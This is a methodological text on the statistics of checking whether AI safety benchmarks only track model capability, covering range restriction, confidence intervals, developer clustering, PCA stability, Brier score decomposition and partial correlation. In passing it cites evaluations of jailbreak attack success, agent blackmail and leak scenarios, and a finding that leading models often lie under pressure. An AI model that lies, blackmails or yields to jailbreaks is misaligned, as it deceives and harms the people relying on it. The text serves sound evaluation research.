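A panel of leading models has a narrower range of capability than one that includes small models, and a narrow range weakens correlations. This is called restriction of range. If a designer selects models by capability, and the relationship is a straight line with the same scatter everywhere, the Pearson correlation in the selected group is

r′ = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

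Here r is the correlation on the full panel, and u is the standard deviation of capability in the selected group divided by its standard deviation on the full panel.

The capabilities scores of all 26 chat models from the 2024 panel have a standard deviation of 2.97, while those of the top eight have one of 0.99, so the ratio u is about 0.33. A correlation of 0.80 on the full panel would then fall to about 0.41 among the top eight. The benchmark would look only moderately related to capability, even though its questions and the underlying relationship had not changed. The formula gives only a rough estimate for rank correlations.

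Conversely, adding a few very small models to a panel of strong ones can produce a high correlation, mainly because the small models do badly on everything. That correlation is weak evidence that capability predicts safety scores among the leading models.

Safety scores can also have a restricted range. When Wang and colleagues tried a single jailbreak template, 11 of 22 models refused every request, so the test couldn't rank those models against each other. They averaged scores across three templates to get a wider spread.

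A correlation can be hard to interpret when the models span a narrow range of capability and the results are pooled across languages. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) tested ten leading models in ten languages. Across the 100 combinations of model and language, accuracy on a multilingual version of MMLU correlated at −0.47 with attack success rate and +0.84 with a cultural sensitivity score. After removing each model's average and each language's average, the correlations were −0.03 and +0.23.

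So the original correlations came mostly from overall differences between models and between languages. In English, for example, the models were more accurate and attacks succeeded less often than in Spanish. But removing the averages also leaves much less variation in accuracy, and this restriction of range would weaken the remaining correlation. The result is good evidence against treating the 100 combinations as separate models, but weaker evidence that capability and safety are unrelated.

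### The missing closed models

The 2024 panel had the opposite limitation, since it included many small models but left out the strongest ones of the time. Probabilities were difficult to obtain from closed models, and some of the testing software didn't work with them. When Ren and colleagues placed GPT-4o on the scale, they found a clear gap between it and the open models.

The published correlations therefore provide no direct evidence about models beyond that gap. A trend among open models may continue, level off or reverse in those models. Developers of closed models also use their own safety training, and sometimes add filters outside the model to block harmful requests.

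Including closed models under the same procedure would have caused other problems. GPT-4o scored 82.9% on the competition problems of MATH but only 68.7% on the school arithmetic of GSM8K. Since the arithmetic is easier, GPT-4o probably wrote some correct answers in a form that the exact-match scoring rejected. Such errors make a model's capabilities score understate its ability.

One solution is to score only the text that models write. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* did this for its panel of open and closed models, telling them, for example, to reply only with a number. Scoring this way makes the results easier to compare, although a model can still lose points by ignoring the instruction.

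### Generations and reasoning settings

When the tested models were released over several years, the effects of capability can be confused with those of release date. Newer models are usually more capable, and their developers may also have trained them more carefully to refuse harmful requests. Suppose release date has a correlation of 0.8 with capability and 0.7 with refusals. Capability and refusals would then have a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, even if they had no other connection. A benchmark designer would classify the refusal test as tracking capability when it actually tracked changes in training practice.

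The reason may not matter to someone who only wants to know whether scores are rising anyway, but it does matter for predicting what happens if a developer trains a larger model with an old safety procedure. Calculating the correlation separately for each model generation would help distinguish the two cases.

Model generations can also differ in ways that don't show up in a single capabilities score. Sha and Zhao analysed 134 agents on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. The first principal component was almost the same as the overall success rate. The second was unrelated to the success rate but separated pre-2025 agents from later ones almost perfectly (AUC 0.97).

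Reasoning settings cause a related problem. Many recent models can reason at length before they answer, and users can often choose how much. More reasoning may raise the capabilities score and change how the model handles a harmful request. If a designer measures capability with reasoning on and safety with it off, the two scores describe different systems. Entering the same model twice, once per setting, also makes the panel look larger than it is.

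A uniform procedure may still treat reasoning models differently. For the blackmail scenarios, Wang and colleagues fixed the randomness of the output for ordinary models but left reasoning models at the provider's default. They also dropped Kimi-K2.6 and two Nemotron-3 models, which gave usable answers to fewer than half of the capability questions or never stopped reasoning. These exclusions followed technical rules and didn't depend on the safety results, but they can still bias a panel if models that fail such checks also tend to behave differently on safety tests.

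### Choosing a panel for a question

The right panel depends on what the designer wants to know.

| Question | Suitable panel | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Does the safety score rise as developers make models more capable? | Chat models over a wide range of capability, with several sizes from each developer | Differences between developers can hide or imitate a trend |
| Among the leading models, is the most capable also the safest? | The leading models themselves, open and closed, with the settings that people use | The narrow range weakens the correlation |
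| Does chat training change what the test measures? | Base and chat versions of the same models | Base models may fail because of the format |
| Has the relationship changed over time? | Similar ranges of models from each generation, analysed separately | Each generation may have few models |

The first question is closest to the original concern about safetywashing. Answering it calls for chat models, because developers make most of their safety claims about models that have finished training. A customer would ask the second question, and can often skip the correlation and compare the candidates' safety scores directly. Sha and Zhao make a similar distinction in their advice on MATH and MuSR. They expect larger models to do better on both benchmarks across sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but expect a trade-off between them among models of 14 to 35 billion.

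A panel that spans a wide range of capability can still be inadequate if it has only a cluster of weak models and a cluster of strong ones. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026), a study of tests of persuasion, uses a panel of 15 models that includes some far apart in capability, such as Llama-3.2-3B and GPT-5.6 Sol, and some close together, such as Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. The models come from four countries and from different model families.

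Models from one family share much of their training data and methods, so they provide less independent evidence than the same number of unrelated models. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* accounts for this by resampling whole families instead of single models when it estimates uncertainty. Choosing the models and the exclusion rules before seeing any safety results prevents a designer from favouring models that give a convenient answer.

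The designer can recalculate the pooled correlation with each developer's models left out in turn. Wang and colleagues did this for R-Judge, which tests whether models recognise unsafe agent records. The correlation between balanced accuracy and MMLU stayed between 0.66 and 0.82 whichever developer they left out. The correlation between specificity and GPQA ranged from −0.24 to +0.21, so even its sign depended on which developers were included.

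The first developer to leave out of the 2024 chat panel would be Alibaba, whose eight Qwen-1.5 models include the two weakest. Removing all eight would narrow the spread of the published capabilities scores by about 15%, so a slightly weaker correlation would not be surprising. A large drop in the correlation or a change of sign would suggest that the original result depended on the Qwen family.

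## How many models are needed?

A capabilities correlation describes the tested models exactly, apart from noise in their scores. To judge whether other models would follow the same pattern, we have to treat the tested models as a sample. Another sample would have given a different correlation, and a confidence interval shows roughly how different.

### An approximate interval

Bonett and Wright (2000), in *Sample Size Requirements for Estimating Pearson, Kendall and Spearman Correlations*, propose an interval for Spearman's ρ that requires only the correlation and the number of models, n. Because ρ can't exceed 1, the uncertainty around a high correlation is lopsided. The first step therefore moves ρ to a scale without limits:

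z = atanh(ρ) = ½ ln[(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)]

On this scale the uncertainty is roughly symmetric, with a standard error of

SE = √[(1 + ρ²/2) / (n − 3)]

The 95% interval runs from z − 1.96 SE to z + 1.96 SE. Applying the inverse function, tanh, to both ends turns them back into correlations.

Ren and colleagues use a correlation of 0.40 as their threshold. For a benchmark exactly at that threshold on their 26 chat models, z is 0.424 and SE is 0.217, so the interval runs from −0.001 to 0.848 on the z scale, or from 0.00 to 0.69 when converted back to a correlation. The benchmark could be unrelated to capability, or it could correlate with capability about as strongly as two capability benchmarks correlate with each other.

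MT-Bench, the conversation test, has a correlation of 0.787 on the same panel. Its interval, 0.53 to 0.91, is also wide but lies entirely above the threshold. For a correlation of −0.64 on seven models, the interval runs from −0.95 to 0.31, so the true correlation could be strongly negative, zero or modestly positive.

Bonett and Wright tested the formula on 20,000 simulated samples for each combination of seven correlations and four sample sizes, from 20 to 200. The intervals contained the true correlation in 94.0% to 95.8% of the samples. Seven models is well below the smallest sample size they tested, so the last interval is only a rough guide. With so few models, one can count the possible rankings instead. Seven models can be ranked in 5,040 ways, and if all were equally likely, a correlation of at least 0.64, positive or negative, would occur about 14% of the time.

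The table gives the interval for three observed correlations on panels of different sizes.

| Models | Observed ρ = 0 | Observed ρ = 0.40 | Observed ρ = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −0.63 to 0.63 | −0.33 to 0.83 | 0.24 to 0.96 |
| 20 | −0.44 to 0.44 | −0.07 to 0.72 | 0.50 to 0.93 |
| 26 | −0.39 to 0.39 | 0.00 to 0.69 | 0.56 to 0.92 |
| 53 | −0.27 to 0.27 | 0.13 to 0.61 | 0.65 to 0.89 |
| 100 | −0.20 to 0.20 | 0.21 to 0.56 | 0.70 to 0.87 |
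| 295 | −0.11 to 0.11 | 0.30 to 0.50 | 0.75 to 0.84 |

According to Bonett and Wright, a designer needs about 295 independent models to estimate a correlation of 0.40 to within about 0.1 either way, compared with 72 for a correlation of 0.80. Halving that margin takes about four times as many models, or 1,173 for a correlation of 0.40.

Often the designer only needs to know whether a benchmark's correlation is above or below a threshold. If the threshold is 0.40 and the observed correlation is 0.80, 15 models are enough to put the whole confidence interval above the threshold. An observed correlation of 0.60 needs 66 models, and 0.50 needs 277.

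With 26 models, any observed correlation between about 0.02 and 0.70 has an interval that includes the 0.40 threshold. Among the 2024 results for chat models, this applies to AdvGLUE (0.655), Chatbot Arena (0.621) and IFEval (0.578), which Ren and colleagues place above the threshold. It also applies to Discrim-Eval (0.332), CrowS-Pairs (0.285) and the red-team part of RuLES (0.161), which they place below it. So 26 models are too few to tell which side these benchmarks would be on for a wider population of models. QuALITY and ETHICS, however, are clearly above the threshold, and the strong negative correlations for sycophancy and WMDP are clearly below zero.

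The weak negative correlations for jailbreaks are less certain. The observed correlation for human-written jailbreaks is −0.314, with an interval from −0.63 to 0.09. TAP is the only one of the three attacks whose interval excludes zero, and it does so narrowly (−0.71 to −0.03).

### Correlations that disappeared

In a study of agent-safety benchmarks, Wang and colleagues found a correlation on a small panel of models that disappeared on a larger one. Across their first seven models, specificity on R-Judge had a correlation of −0.64 with safety on AgentHarm. This suggested a trade-off, since models that completed less of a harmful task seemed more likely to label harmless records unsafe. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02.

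They then drew random sets of seven models from the 18. A quarter of these sets had a correlation of at least 0.5 in absolute value, even though the correlation across all 18 was close to zero. Chance would produce about the same result, since about 27% of the possible orders of seven models give a correlation that large when two benchmarks are unrelated. The trade-off didn't return with the other three R-Judge metrics either, which gave correlations between −0.05 and −0.29 on the larger panel.

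Another of their early results was effectively a capabilities correlation, though they didn't call it one. R-Judge specificity had a correlation of 0.85 with MMLU on the first nine models, but 0.16 on 20 models. A designer who stopped at nine would have reported that the metric tracks capability very closely, when on 20 models it hardly does.

In the third case, the partial correlation between R-Judge specificity and avoiding blackmail or leaks, controlling for capability, was +0.37 on 20 models and fell to +0.23 when Wang and colleagues added five more. They had decided beforehand to stop pursuing the result if the correlation fell below 0.30, so they did not run R-Judge on any more models.

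This kind of shrinkage is common when researchers follow up striking results, because large correlations attract attention and, on a small panel, chance has often inflated the largest ones. The study needed more models. Asking each model more questions would not have helped much, because most of the scores were already precise compared with the differences between models.

### What a panel can detect

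Wang and colleagues estimated that with 18 models, a true correlation has to be about 0.62 for a test to have 80% statistical power, meaning an 80% chance of a statistically significant result. If the true correlation is 0.40, the power is only about 35%.

Low power also exaggerates the results that reach significance. With 18 models, an observed correlation must be at least about 0.47 to differ significantly from zero at the usual 5% level. If the true value is 0.40, every significant positive result is an overestimate.

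According to *Table of sample sizes required for tests*, from MRC CBU, a brain research unit in Cambridge, a sample of 8/r² provides at least 80% power to detect a Pearson correlation of r. Detecting a correlation of 0.40 would therefore take 50 models, and a panel of 26 could reliably detect correlations of about 0.55 or more. Spearman correlations need slightly larger samples. Showing that a correlation isn't zero takes fewer models than measuring it closely, which is why 50 is so far below 300.

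After adjusting for capability, Wang and colleagues found no significant relationship between success on customer-service tasks and any of the three safety benchmarks with broad coverage. The largest partial correlation was 0.23 in absolute value, but the intervals ran from −0.79 to 0.23 for AgentHarm and from −0.28 to 0.62 for InjecAgent, so either benchmark could have a substantial relationship with task success. Wang and colleagues say the result doesn't establish that safety scores and task success are separate.

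### Models are not independent

The formula assumes that every model is an independent draw from a population. The 26 chat models of 2024 aren't independent, because they came from only eight developers. Alibaba's eight Qwen-1.5 models and Meta's five Llama models make up half of the panel. Mistral and the Technology Innovation Institute, which makes Falcon, contributed three each, Google, 01.AI and DeepSeek two each, and Databricks one.

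If Alibaba's training made one Qwen-1.5 model unusually willing to refuse, it probably affected the other seven as well.

A standard approximation shows how much this could matter:

effective number of models ≈ n / [1 + (k − 1)ab]

Here a is the share of the variation in capability that lies between developers, and b is the same share for the part of the safety score that capability doesn't predict. k is the average, over all models, of the size of the group each model belongs to. It is 4.6 for the 2024 chat panel because many of the models belong to the large Qwen group.

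If a and b were both 0.5 (invented values), the 26 models would be equivalent to about 14 independent ones, and the interval for a correlation of 0.40 would widen from [0.00, 0.69] to [−0.19, 0.78]. If each developer offers models across the whole range of capability, however, a is close to zero and the effective number stays close to 26. Testing several sizes from one developer is therefore more useful than testing several models of similar capability.

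Public leaderboards list thousands of models, but many are modified versions of the same few base models, so a panel of 300 independent ones is not easy to assemble. Ilić and Gignac discarded most of their original list as near-copies, and many of the remaining models would still have shared a base model.

### Resampling developers

Bootstrapping estimates uncertainty without a formula. In the simplest version, a researcher draws 26 models at random from the panel of 26, allowing repeats, and recalculates the correlation. The researcher does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the correlations form a 95% confidence interval. This version still treats the models as independent.

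A cluster bootstrap draws whole developers or model families instead. With eight developers, each draw picks eight, again allowing repeats, and includes all of a developer's models each time that developer is picked. Some draws contain the Qwen models twice, and about a third don't contain them at all. If the correlation depends heavily on one developer, it will change a lot between draws and the interval will be wide.

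Wang and colleagues applied this method to the partial correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and their jailbreak test and got an interval of 0.17 to 0.97. With eight developers there are only 6,435 different combinations, so the team could cover them all. The formula, adjusted for the partial correlation but treating the 19 models as independent, would give a narrower interval of about 0.33 to 0.90.

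Resampling developers can also change a conclusion. In the same study, AgentHarm appeared to be more closely related to jailbreak safety than to avoiding blackmail or leaks, by 0.59. Resampling single models gave an interval of 0.07 to 1.10 for this difference, but resampling developers gave 0.00 to 1.10, which includes zero.

Resampling developers instead of models doesn't always widen the interval. For the difference between capability's correlation with task success and its correlation with avoiding blackmail or leaks, resampling developers gave an interval of 0.59 to 1.49, slightly narrower than the 0.49 to 1.48 from resampling models. Both intervals exclude zero, so the difference seems to hold within the panel under either method.

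A cluster bootstrap is itself unreliable with only eight developers, because they give little information about how much developers vary in general. Wang and colleagues treat their intervals as descriptions, not calibrated tests. The intervals also can't correct for models that never entered the panel. When the researchers assigned a safety score of 0.90 to two models that had no usable AgentHarm result, the partial correlation dropped from 0.72 to 0.46, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.90.

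*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* is more reliable here because it has 31 model families to resample. It also repeated its analyses separately on the 27 models released before October 2024 and the 26 released after, and the results held for both groups. Each group is too small to confirm the correlation between any one pair of benchmarks, but it can support averages over many pairs.

Leaving out one developer at a time is a simpler check and needs only eight recalculations on the 2024 panel. When Wang and colleagues did this for the supposed trade-off between R-Judge and AgentHarm, the correlation on 18 models ranged from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on which developer they left out. The correlation between InjecAgent and AgentHarm varied less: it was −0.33 on the full panel and ranged from −0.51 to −0.23 with one developer left out.

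This range is not a confidence interval, because each recalculation keeps most of the panel and the results therefore vary less than results from entirely new models would. A narrow range shows that no single developer's models produced the correlation, but adding models from another developer might still change it.

### When the component is unstable

A small panel of models also makes the capabilities score uncertain if the score comes from principal component analysis (PCA). The weight PCA gives each benchmark depends on the correlations between benchmarks, and each correlation is an estimate with its own confidence interval.

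Wang and colleagues ran an exploratory PCA on 18 models and five measures: MMLU, GPQA, R-Judge specificity, InjecAgent and AgentHarm. The first component accounted for 48.7% of the variation. When they used ranks instead of scores, this fell to 40.8%. When they left out one developer's models at a time, the score-based share ranged from 38.4% to 52.7%. Leaving out Meta's models also changed the sign of AgentHarm's weight relative to the other measures.

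MMLU's weight also depended on the source of the scores. It was 0.42 when the researchers used results that developers had published, and 0.74 when they ran the tests themselves under one procedure.

Horn's parallel analysis tests whether a component reflects more than chance. A researcher repeatedly generates random data with the same number of models and measures as the real data, but no real relationships, and records the largest eigenvalue each time. The researcher then keeps a component from the real data only if its eigenvalue exceeds, say, 95% of the random ones.

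The comparison is needed because PCA always finds a direction in which the models differ most, even in noise. With five unrelated measures and an unlimited number of models, each component would account for 20% of the variation. When Wang and colleagues shuffled the columns of their data for 18 models, the largest eigenvalue was typically 1.71, which divided by the five measures is 34% of the variation.

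The threshold for keeping a component was an eigenvalue of 2.18. The rank-based share of 40.8% corresponds to 2.04, so the analysis kept no components. The original share of 48.7% corresponds to 2.44, which would have passed the threshold. Because the result depends on the type of correlation, Wang and colleagues make no claim about an underlying factor.

This finding doesn't undermine the component in the 2024 safetywashing work. Wang and colleagues' PCA mixed safety and capability benchmarks that were only weakly correlated, with a median correlation of 0.22. The capability benchmarks that Ren and colleagues analysed were much more closely correlated, and their first component had an eigenvalue of about 8.5, whereas random data for 26 models and twelve benchmarks seldom gives much more than 3. The risk is greater for a designer who builds a new score from a few hard tests on a small panel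 of leading models. Wang and colleagues avoided this risk in their main analysis by using a simple average of two tests.

### How analysis choices change agreement

Much of this applies to any comparison between two benchmarks. In *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024) studied how researchers check a new benchmark against established ones. Using results for more than 200 models, they found that several choices, often made without explanation, could change the conclusion. They also released BenchBench, a software package for making such comparisons consistently.

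The study's main measure was Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. For the same data, τ is usually closer to zero than Spearman's ρ. With normally distributed scores, a ρ of 0.40 corresponds to a τ of about 0.27, so the two need different thresholds. Pearson correlations in the study were about 0.2 higher than τ, yet some researchers had applied the same threshold to both.

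The choice of models had a large effect on the measured agreement between benchmarks. With only a few models, the standard deviation of τ across random sets of models approached 0.25. The agreement between Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99 depending on the models chosen. Agreement was also lower among models with neighbouring ranks than among models drawn from the whole range, as expected from restriction of range.

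The choice of reference benchmark also affected the results. AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, had a τ of 0.82 with Chatbot Arena but only 0.57 with MT-Bench, although both references supposedly measure similar abilities. Perlitz and colleagues recommend averaging several references, which is a good reason to use a broad capabilities score instead of a single test such as MMLU. They also recommend choosing models at random and reporting agreement for both wide and narrow ranges of models. Together, their recommendations reduced the standard deviation of the results from 0.31 to 0.10.

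They advise using at least ten models and preferably more. Ten is too few for a capabilities correlation near the threshold, since an observed 0.40 would have a confidence interval from −0.33 to 0.83. The reduction in standard deviation may also overstate how reliable the results are for new models, because larger random sets from a fixed list have more models in common, and this alone makes their results more alike.

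Another suggestion is to replace fixed thresholds with a comparison. A benchmark counts as agreeing with a reference if its correlation with that reference is no more than one standard deviation below the average for other suitable benchmarks. The twelve capability benchmarks of 2024 have an average correlation of 0.83 with the chat models' capabilities score, with a standard deviation of about 0.075. By this rule, a safety benchmark with a correlation above roughly 0.75 would count as another capability test. MT-Bench and GPQA would qualify, but SafetyBench (0.717) would not. The cut-off is somewhat too high because each of the twelve benchmarks is part of the score it is compared with.

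The scoring rule can affect the correlation as much as the models do. *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?* (2026) compares two benchmarks, GSO and SWE-fficiency, on eight submissions that appear on both. Their official rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.452. Rescoring the SWE-fficiency results with GSO's type of pass mark raised it to 0.762, while rescoring the available GSO results with SWE-fficiency's formula lowered it to 0.238. With eight entries, as in the earlier worked example, a few changes in rank can move ρ this far. The comparison shows that the scoring rule mattered for these submissions, but it gives only a rough idea of how much it would matter for others.

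### Screening dozens of benchmarks

Testing many benchmarks also makes chance results more likely. If a researcher tests 20 benchmarks that have no relationship with capability, each at the 5% significance level, on average one will appear to have a relationship. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one false positive is 64%.

The Bonferroni correction accounts for multiple tests by dividing the significance level by the number of tests. With 26 models, a single correlation must be at least about 0.39 in absolute value to differ significantly from zero. Correcting for 20 benchmarks raises this threshold to about 0.57, which also makes real relationships harder to detect.

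A significance test against zero doesn't help much in finding the benchmarks most distinct from capability. If 20 benchmarks all had a true correlation of 0.40 with capability, then on a panel of 26 models with independent errors, the lowest observed correlation would typically be about 0.02 and the highest about 0.68. The benchmarks would seem to range from unrelated to capability to closely tracking it. If the benchmark with the lowest correlation were tested again on new models, its correlation would probably be higher.

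The errors aren't independent, because every benchmark in such a table uses the same models. If a panel contains several weak models with unusually thorough safety training, many refusal benchmarks will have lower correlations at once. Eighteen correlations from one panel therefore aren't 18 separate pieces of evidence, and the finding that about half of them exceed 0.40 could change with a different panel.

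Wang and colleagues calculated nine partial correlations between safety benchmarks and outside outcomes. The correlation between AgentHarm and jailbreaks had a p-value of about 0.0005, and the other eight had p-values of 0.11 or higher. A Bonferroni correction for nine tests would raise the smallest p-value to about 0.005, which is still significant. They do not claim that the result survives correction, because they added outcomes and analyses after seeing earlier results, so the exact number of tests to correct for is unknown.

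The same problem arises when a benchmark designer tries several scoring rules and publishes only the one with the lowest capabilities correlation. Readers can allow for this only if the designer also reports the correlations for the dropped rules.

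## What does a high correlation show?

A capabilities correlation of 0.80, on a panel large enough to make chance an unlikely cause, has at least four possible explanations. The benchmark may be a capability test labeled as a safety test. Greater capability may improve the safety property itself; for example, a model that knows more medicine may give patients fewer dangerous answers. Developers may have given their newer and larger models more safety training. Or the benchmark may share a format with the capability tests, such as multiple choice, so that skill with the format raises both scores.

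Ren and colleagues read a high correlation as a sign that the benchmark probably measures capability instead of a distinct safety attribute. That is one of the four explanations, and the correlation alone isn't enough to distinguish it from the others. The table lists evidence that could distinguish them.

| Explanation | What to check | Expected result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
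| The benchmark measures capability under another name | A different measure of the same safety property | It doesn't improve with capability |
| Capability improves the safety property | A different measure of the same safety property | It improves with capability too |
| More capable models had more safety training | Models with the same safety training, or none | The correlation weakens |
| The tests share a format | The same questions in another format | The correlation weakens |

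A high correlation can have several causes at once. The multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA has a correlation with capabilities of 0.812 for chat models and 0.697 for base models. Base models have had no safety training, so differences in that training can't be the main cause.

The correlation is somewhat weaker when models write their own answers instead of choosing them. The combined score for truthful and informative answers then has a capabilities correlation of 0.729 for chat models and 0.496 for base models. Format may therefore explain part of the original result, especially for base models, although writing an answer also takes different skills from choosing one.

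Whether TruthfulQA measures capability under another name or a safety property that capability improves depends on what a developer claims. A higher score is reasonable evidence that a model is more accurate, and repeating fewer misconceptions is a real improvement. But it is poor evidence that the model is more honest, meaning that it says what it believes. Honesty needs a separate measure, such as the MASK benchmark's honesty score, which didn't rise with scale. Ren and colleagues also found that leading models often lied under pressure despite high scores on truthfulness benchmarks.

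### Safety training and format

A high correlation might reflect how AI development has gone so far and reveal little about the benchmark, if newer models are both more capable and trained more carefully for safety. The commenter shash42 raised this possibility under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a forum post in which adamk, Ren and colleagues (2024) summarised the safetywashing paper. The commenter added that a benchmark designer could artificially lower the correlation by picking more models with extra safety training.

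The co-author who posts as adamk agreed that the correlations don't establish causation and may not persist in models trained with new safety techniques. He thought the method made most sense among models trained with the same mix of techniques, or even within one model family. An earlier draft of the paper emphasized this idea more.

He also expected training on human preferences to make truthfulness and low toxicity correlate more strongly with capability. But the differences between base and chat models were smaller and less consistent than the team had expected. The correlation for TruthfulQA rose, while the correlation for ToxiGen, the toxicity test, fell from 0.560 in base models to 0.307 in chat models.

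The most direct test would be to train models of several sizes with one safety procedure, then repeat this on the same models with a second procedure. If the safety score rises with size under both, unequal safety training isn't needed to explain the correlation. This is expensive, and only developers can do it for leading models. Outside researchers usually have to compare models within a family or release period, which leaves few models for each correlation.

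Since 1959, psychologists have used a design that helps separate the effects of a test's format from those of the property it measures. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring each of several properties by each of several methods. A researcher could test refusal and knowledge each in two formats, multiple choice and written answers. If the property affects scores more than the format does, scores on the two refusal tests should correlate more strongly than scores on the two multiple-choice tests.

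*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* reports a case where a benchmark's format seems to matter more than its topic. The model ranking from SGBench's multiple-choice refusal test was closer to those from other multiple-choice benchmarks than to those from refusal benchmarks with written responses. Similarly, the race and gender versions of one bias benchmark ranked models more alike than two different benchmarks about gender did. This is weaker evidence than asking the same questions in both formats would provide, because existing benchmarks differ in their questions as well as their format.

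How researchers present the questions may matter too. The study compared its rankings with those of HELM, an older collection of benchmark results. HELM's prompts included some worked examples, while the study's included none. The rankings had an average correlation of only 0.25 on four benchmarks where models wrote short answers that had to match a key exactly, compared with 0.74 on the other ten. But the two sources had only three models in common, so both averages are very rough.

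### Why the Brier score tracks accuracy

Calibration is the clearest case because algebra shows where the correlation comes from. The simplest form of the Brier score is the average squared difference between the model's confidence c in its chosen answer and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A lower score is better.

Take all the answers that a model gives with confidence c, and suppose a share p of them is right. The right answers each contribute (1 − c)² and the wrong ones c², so the average is

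p(1 − c)² + (1 − p)c² = (p − c)² + p(1 − p)

The first term on the right is the square of the calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and success. The second term, called refinement, doesn't contain c and is small when the model is nearly always right. The root mean square (RMS) calibration error is the square root of the first term's average over all levels of confidence, so it leaves out refinement.

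The table shows three invented cases. To keep the arithmetic simple, each model has the same confidence in every answer.

| | Accuracy | Confidence | Squared calibration error | Refinement | Brier score | RMS calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 60% | 0.00 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.00 |
| Model B | 90% | 100% | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Model A before recalibration | 60% | 80% | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.20 |

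Model A is perfectly calibrated and model B is overconfident, but B has a much better Brier score because it is more accurate. B's refinement is better by 0.15, so its confidence would have to be wrong by about 39 percentage points, the square root of 0.15, to cancel that advantage. Calibration errors are squared, so an error of 10 or 20 points adds only 0.01 or 0.04 to the score. Differences in accuracy therefore usually determine how models rank on the Brier score.

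This explains why Ren and colleagues found that, across chat models on MMLU, accuracy correlated at 0.955 with the Brier score but only 0.201 with RMS calibration error (both reversed so that higher is better). For image classifiers on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.985 and 0.152.

With the simple formula, refinement is largest when accuracy is 50%, so a model that guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence in each answer would get 0.188, better than model A. Ren and colleagues avoid this by averaging the squared errors over all the answer options. The score then improves with accuracy even among weak models. On four-option questions, a calibrated model that splits its remaining confidence evenly among the other options gets 0.188 at 25% accuracy, 0.167 at 50% and 0.047 at 90%.

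Their results allow a further check. Temperature tuning rescales a model's confidence, usually to reduce its calibration error, without changing which answer it prefers. If refinement causes the high correlation, reducing the calibration error should make the Brier score track accuracy even more closely. With tuning, the correlation for chat models rose from 0.955 to 0.999 on MMLU and from 0.834 to 0.967 on MedQA, the medical exam questions. It didn't change on PIQA, where it was already 0.992.

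RMS calibration error doesn't always have a low correlation with accuracy. On PIQA, the correlation for chat models was 0.479 before tuning and −0.070 after. Leaving refinement out of the formula removes the direct link with accuracy, but more accurate models can still happen to be better calibrated.

### Comparing methods on one model

The last row of the table shows why the Brier score can still be useful. Suppose model A is 80% confident in every answer, and a new method lowers its confidence to 60%. Accuracy and refinement stay the same, so the Brier score improves from 0.28 to 0.24 only because calibration improves. Any method that only rescales confidence and keeps different confidence levels distinct leaves refinement unchanged. If the method retrains the model, refinement may change too, so researchers should report calibration and refinement separately.

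Ren and colleagues recommend RMS calibration error even for comparisons on one model, because it isolates calibration and is less noisy. However, refinement is also relevant to safety, because it measures how well a model's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose two models are both right 75% of the time. The first is always 75% confident. The second is 95% confident in half of its answers and 55% confident in the rest, and is right at exactly those rates. Both have an RMS calibration error of 0, but the second is more useful to someone deciding which answers to check. Its refinement is lower, at 0.148 compared with 0.188 for the first.

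Researchers can also hold the model fixed when they study other properties. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) tested three ways of adjusting a model's internal activity while it generates text. They raised Llama-3.3-70B's honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to between 75.5% and 81.2%, with the largest gains in scenarios about known or provided facts. The underlying model was the same throughout, so a larger or better-trained model can't explain these gains. To show that the improvement is differential, researchers would also need to check that the adjustments left capability roughly unchanged.

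### Does the test add anything beyond capability?

For most safety tests, no formula splits the score into a capability part and a safety part. A researcher can instead check whether the test predicts some outcome, such as how rarely a model causes incidents in use, better than capability alone does. Partial correlation does this by removing what capability predicts in both the test and the outcome. If r_to is the correlation between the test and the outcome, r_tc the one between the test and capability, and r_oc the one between the outcome and capability, then

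partial correlation = (r_to − r_tc r_oc) / √[(1 − r_tc²)(1 − r_oc²)]

Suppose the test has a correlation of 0.6 with the outcome and 0.8 with capability, and the outcome has one of 0.7 with capability. Then

(0.6 − 0.8 × 0.7) / √[(1 − 0.64)(1 − 0.49)] = 0.04 / 0.43 = 0.09

Capability alone would produce a correlation of 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 between the test and the outcome. Someone who already knows the models' capabilities scores would therefore learn very little from the test, even though it seemed to predict the outcome well.

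A test can have a partial correlation near zero and still measure the right thing. If capability improves the safety property, controlling for capability also removes most of the differences in safety that the test picked up. The test would then add little to predictions based on capability alone.

Noise in the capabilities score can also make a test appear to add something when it doesn't, because controlling for a noisy score removes only part of capability's influence. Suppose the test and the outcome have true correlations of 0.8 and 0.7 with capability and 0.56 with each other. The true partial correlation is then 0. If 30% of the variation in the capabilities score is noise, the first two correlations drop to about 0.67 and 0.59, and the partial correlation comes out at 0.28. In the first example, if 10% of the variation in the capabilities score were noise, the partial correlation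 without that noise would be −0.06 instead of 0.09.

A capability measure can also be precise but too narrow. Wang and colleagues adjusted for MMLU and GPQA, which don't cover tool use. If a safety test and an outcome both depend on skill with tools, some of that skill's effect will remain after the adjustment. They tried a test of tool use, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, in a pilot, but its scores rewarded strict syntax in tool calls. They warn that errors in the capability measure can also weaken partial correlations. A poor measure tends to leave the result closer to the unadjusted correlation, whether that is higher or lower.

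To calculate partial correlations from ranks, they ranked the models on the test, the outcome and capability. They then used the capability ranks to predict the other two sets of ranks, subtracted the predictions from the actual ranks, and took the Spearman correlation of the remainders. This gives roughly the same answer as putting Spearman correlations into the partial correlation formula.

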